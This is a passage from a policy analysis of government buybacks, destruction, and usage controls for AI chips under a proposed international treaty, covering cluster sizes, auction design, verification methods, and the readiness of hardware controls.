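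Software progress also weakens limits on small clusters. To keep preventing the same level of AI ability, MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them. So their treaty would restrict research on algorithms as well as hardware.

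Sudden advances in training efficiency are another concern. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for training about 7.2-fold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. A government could plan for a steady threefold gain each year by tightening its limits annually, but it would have little warning of a jump like that.

A buyback might also slow software progress, because researchers need chips to test new methods. If a smaller stock meant fewer experiments, the threefold rate would fall and the delays above would be longer. The effect would depend on who gave up their chips. Most chips do not belong to the leading AI developers, and a company that gave up the ones running its recommender systems would hardly slow research.

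## How would a buyback have to be designed, and which owners would it reach?

Which owners a buyback should approach depends on its purpose. If a government wants to find chips it does not know about, payments work best for small clusters. If it wants to reduce total computing power, it has to buy from the hyperscalers, which own most of it. In large data centres, however, supervising the chips may be cheaper than buying them.

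### What payment can do at each size of cluster

Scher and colleagues rated how well several tools for bringing chips under supervision would work on clusters of different sizes. One tool, "storage and compensation programs", includes buying chips outright.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration | Role of storage and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
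| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | None |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | None |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Very useful |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

The times assume that the chips run at half their peak speed. The draft treaty allows at most 10²⁴ operations per training run.

Governments can find a data centre with 10,000 chips without paying anyone, because satellite images show its cooling equipment and substation, and sales records identify its owner. It can then keep running in place under supervision. Smaller sites are harder to find. For a cluster of 100 chips, Scher and colleagues give satellites no role and rate sales records as only somewhat useful. Payment is then one of the better tools, along with mandatory reporting and sting operations. Finding small clusters matters because 1,000 chips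 could complete a forbidden training run in under two weeks.

Small clusters hold little of the world's computing power, however. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies and attributed 1.12 million to China, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The other 3.36 million, about a sixth of the total, belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. That is a rough upper limit on the number in small clusters, because some of those companies run large data centres. Buying all 3.36 million would cost about $128 billion at $38,000 each, and growth at a nine-month doubling time would replace them in about ten weeks.

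The ratings therefore suit a search but would mislead a government that wanted to reduce the total amount of installed hardware, because it would have to buy mainly from the companies for which Scher and colleagues give payment no role.

### Matching the method to the owner

There are too few hyperscalers for a competitive auction, just as there were too few lignite companies in Germany, so a government would have to negotiate with each one. In return for payment, it could ask for the clusters with the most years of use left, a limit on new purchases and a promise not to sue. The price would be hard to set. A settlement based on H100 rents in October 2025 would have been about 40% too low a year later. One possible solution, based on LEAG's contract, is to agree on a formula at the start and calculate the lost income when each cluster closes.

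Permission to open a new data centre may be more persuasive than money to companies that spend up to $200 billion a year on capital projects. A hyperscaler might retire existing clusters in exchange, much as RWE traded earlier closures for extra time at two of its lignite units. But the new chips would count as replacement (r) and could easily provide more computing capacity than the company gave up.

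There are many more mid-sized cloud firms and businesses with their own clusters, so an auction among them could show what prices they would accept. The government would have to account for how long the chips would otherwise stay in use. Suppose one firm asks $20,000 per H100-equivalent for chips with a year left, and another asks $36,000 for chips with three years left. Ranking bids by price alone would favour the first firm, even though its chips would cost $20,000 for each year of computing removed and the second firm's would cost $12,000.

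A chip auction could avoid a shortage of bids like the one in the later rounds of Germany's auctions by tying its maximum price to a rental index. Bidders who had pledged their chips as collateral would need their lender's consent before bidding, or they might win and then be unable to deliver.

For universities, small firms and individuals, a fixed price for each chip model, as in New Zealand's gun buyback, would be simpler than an auction, because a laboratory with 32 chips is unlikely to have staff who can prepare a bid. Adverse selection matters less when the aim is to find clusters.

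Some of these owners will still need computing power. Scher and colleagues suggest consolidating their chips in monitored facilities, where the owners could use them remotely, perhaps with subsidised electricity. Owners of smuggled chips would probably come forward only if the government also promised not to prosecute them.

### From registration to audit

The first step is to register the chips. The draft treaty requires each country to list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its clusters, along with the links between them, and to update the list every 90 days. Inspectors would go to the largest data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips.

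The draft is inconsistent about the smallest clusters. Its main text gives countries 120 days to consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but its timetable allows two years to find those between 16 and 100. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged schedule gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

The cutoff date for eligibility should fall before registration begins. The offer should identify each chip by serial number. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the ships to be scrapped by name, which kept countries from substituting less valuable ones. The contract should also limit what sellers may buy afterwards, as Western Australia's caps on gun ownership did.

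Chips could go missing during the handover. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips and lets inspectors watch the transfer. Destroying the chips on site would avoid most of these transfers.

Inspectors would check each serial number against the register, but an owner could copy a label onto a worthless chip. For the H100, inspectors could also switch the chip on and confirm its identity from a signed report, which it produces using secret keys that Nvidia builds in at the factory (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A dead chip cannot produce this report, which is one reason to pay less for broken chips, as Scher and colleagues propose. A low price would also discourage people from importing scrap to sell to the government.

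The government should pay only after inspectors have certified that the chips are destroyed. Later, auditors could compare sales records with the register and visit a random sample of sellers to look for replacement chips. These visits have to be unannounced. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the American bill for allowing "periodic" inspections, because owners who know the date can move chips out beforehand.

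### What counts as destroyed

An accelerator combines a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package, which is mounted on a board with power circuits. A fault in one part can leave the others working. If a power circuit fails, a repair shop may be able to fix the board or move the package to another board. If the processor fails, the memory beside it may still be good enough to sell.

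The draft treaty counts a broken or surplus chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. It prohibits destroying chips without supervision and salvaging or reselling their parts without permission. The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to a future annex.

A sensible standard would be that nobody could recover a working processor or memory stack from the remains. Shredding the whole package into small pieces would meet it. Cutting the board, removing the connectors or locking the software would not, because someone could reverse the damage, as people did with Queensland's "inoperable" guns. A government could let manufacturers recover the memory under supervision to save some of its value, but it would then have to track the memory as closely as the chips, because new accelerators need the same parts.

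Future chips might be easier to disable permanently. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a design called flexHEG, which seals each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small security processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the chip would blow many of its own microscopic fuses and never work again. Existing accelerators lack this mechanism, so inspectors would have to destroy them physically.

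### Alternatives to surrender

A government could also leave the chips with their owners and control how they are used. The table uses the H100 from the earlier worked example, which has three years of use left.

| Option | Cost per chip | Can someone reverse it? | What inspectors must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender and destruction | About $38,000 | No | That the right chip arrived and nothing usable remains |
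| Monitored consolidation | Supervision, and moving costs for small clusters | Yes, by expelling the inspectors | What the chip computes, for as long as it runs |
| Fitting usage controls | Perhaps $350 to $3,500 | Yes, by removing or defeating the controls | That the controls are intact and their records are true |
| Paying owners to switch off | About $23,000 for the first year | Yes, by switching the chip back on | That the chip stays off |

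Under monitored consolidation, large data centres would get cameras and tamper-evident equipment, and small clusters would have to move, because supervising a site costs much the same whatever its size. Suppose that one guard post, staffed around the clock, costs $500,000 a year. That is $50 a year per chip at a site with 10,000 chips, but more than $31,000 at a site with 16. Buying the 16 chips would be cheaper than guarding them for more than about 15 months. Moving them would usually be cheaper than either, so buybacks would be left for owners who refuse to move their chips or no longer want them.

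Usage controls would allow only some kinds of work. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a finished model send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this difference by dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see the owner's code.

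This limit would weaken as developers learn to train models over slow connections. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on the forum GreaterWrong, describes a more detailed control. Devices called network taps would record the traffic between servers and give inspectors only a hash of each record, a short code that does not reveal the contents. Inspectors would later choose records at random, and the owner would have to submit them to isolated computers, which would check them against the rules. The owner could not substitute a false record, because its hash would not match.

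Nobody has built the system the draft proposes. It is meant to use existing components, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The table's range of $350 to $3,500 is 1% to 10% of a server price of $35,000 per chip. The same percentages of what owners paid for all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be $3.6 billion to $36 billion, well below the $76 billion estimated above for buying a tenth of those chips.

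Paying owners to switch chips off resembles paying American farmers to take cropland out of production. It would cost three fifths of a chip's purchase price in the first year and about the full price over the chip's remaining life, so it suits a short pause, perhaps while engineers install controls. Inspectors could check compliance partly from electricity meters, since a site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts when running. A few hundred chips would hardly show on the meter, so inspectors would also need cameras or seals. Owners could restart the chips much faster than German companies restarted their coal plants.

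### How ready the technology is

In April 2026 Ansari assessed 20 hardware controls. They included:

- in use or ready now: on-site inspections, rough power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records;
- possible with ordinary engineering: chip registers, and checking a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places;
- still in need of research: counting operations on the chip itself, remote off-switches and flexHEG.

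Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into enough of the stock.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what chips are doing. Network taps and sensors could be fitted to existing chips, but without substantial further research, cheats could probably get around them. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal people for a secret project.

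Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in November 2024. They thought engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2026, Ansari still placed the design among those without a working prototype.

Location tracking is further along. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the number sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia does not say that the tool checks what the chips compute.

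The US Congress is considering a wider requirement in the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March covers chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country, but not chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's capacity is.

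### Would controls on use make removal unnecessary?

If inspectors can stop chips from doing forbidden work, destroying them seems wasteful. Owners could keep running existing models, and governments would save tens of billions of dollars and could relax the rules if the danger passed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work would together prevent violations at supervised sites. If doubts remained, authorities could cut power to the whole site. On this view, governments mainly need to find unsupervised chips, and payment is only one way to do that.

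Supporters of removal reply that existing chips lack controls strong enough to withstand a determined government. According to the treaty notes on *If Anyone Builds It*, bringing chips into supervised sites is currently the only feasible alternative to destroying them all. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that even if every new chip had secure controls, the old ones would keep running without them through a long transition.

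The argument for removing old chips is strongest if governments also limit production. In the earlier projections, where each chip lasts four years, today's chips would make up about 4% of the stock after three years if sales kept growing, 25% if governments froze sales at their latest level, and all of it if sales stopped.

Destruction is also easier to verify than use, because inspectors need to confirm it only once and never need to see the owner's code or data. As a precedent, inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 production sites that countries declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But destruction certificates cover only the chips that owners hand over, so governments would still have to search for hidden ones, as they would under usage controls.

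Usage controls would fail if a government left the agreement and kept its chips. The draft treaty requires a departing country to give a year's notice and to send its clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or permanently disable them. A government that wanted to build forbidden AI would probably refuse. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

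Scher and colleagues mention two less drastic precautions than destroying the chips in advance. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, or countries could place important clusters in third countries that could seize them. According to Ansari, secure off-switches still need research, so only the second option is possible with current technology.
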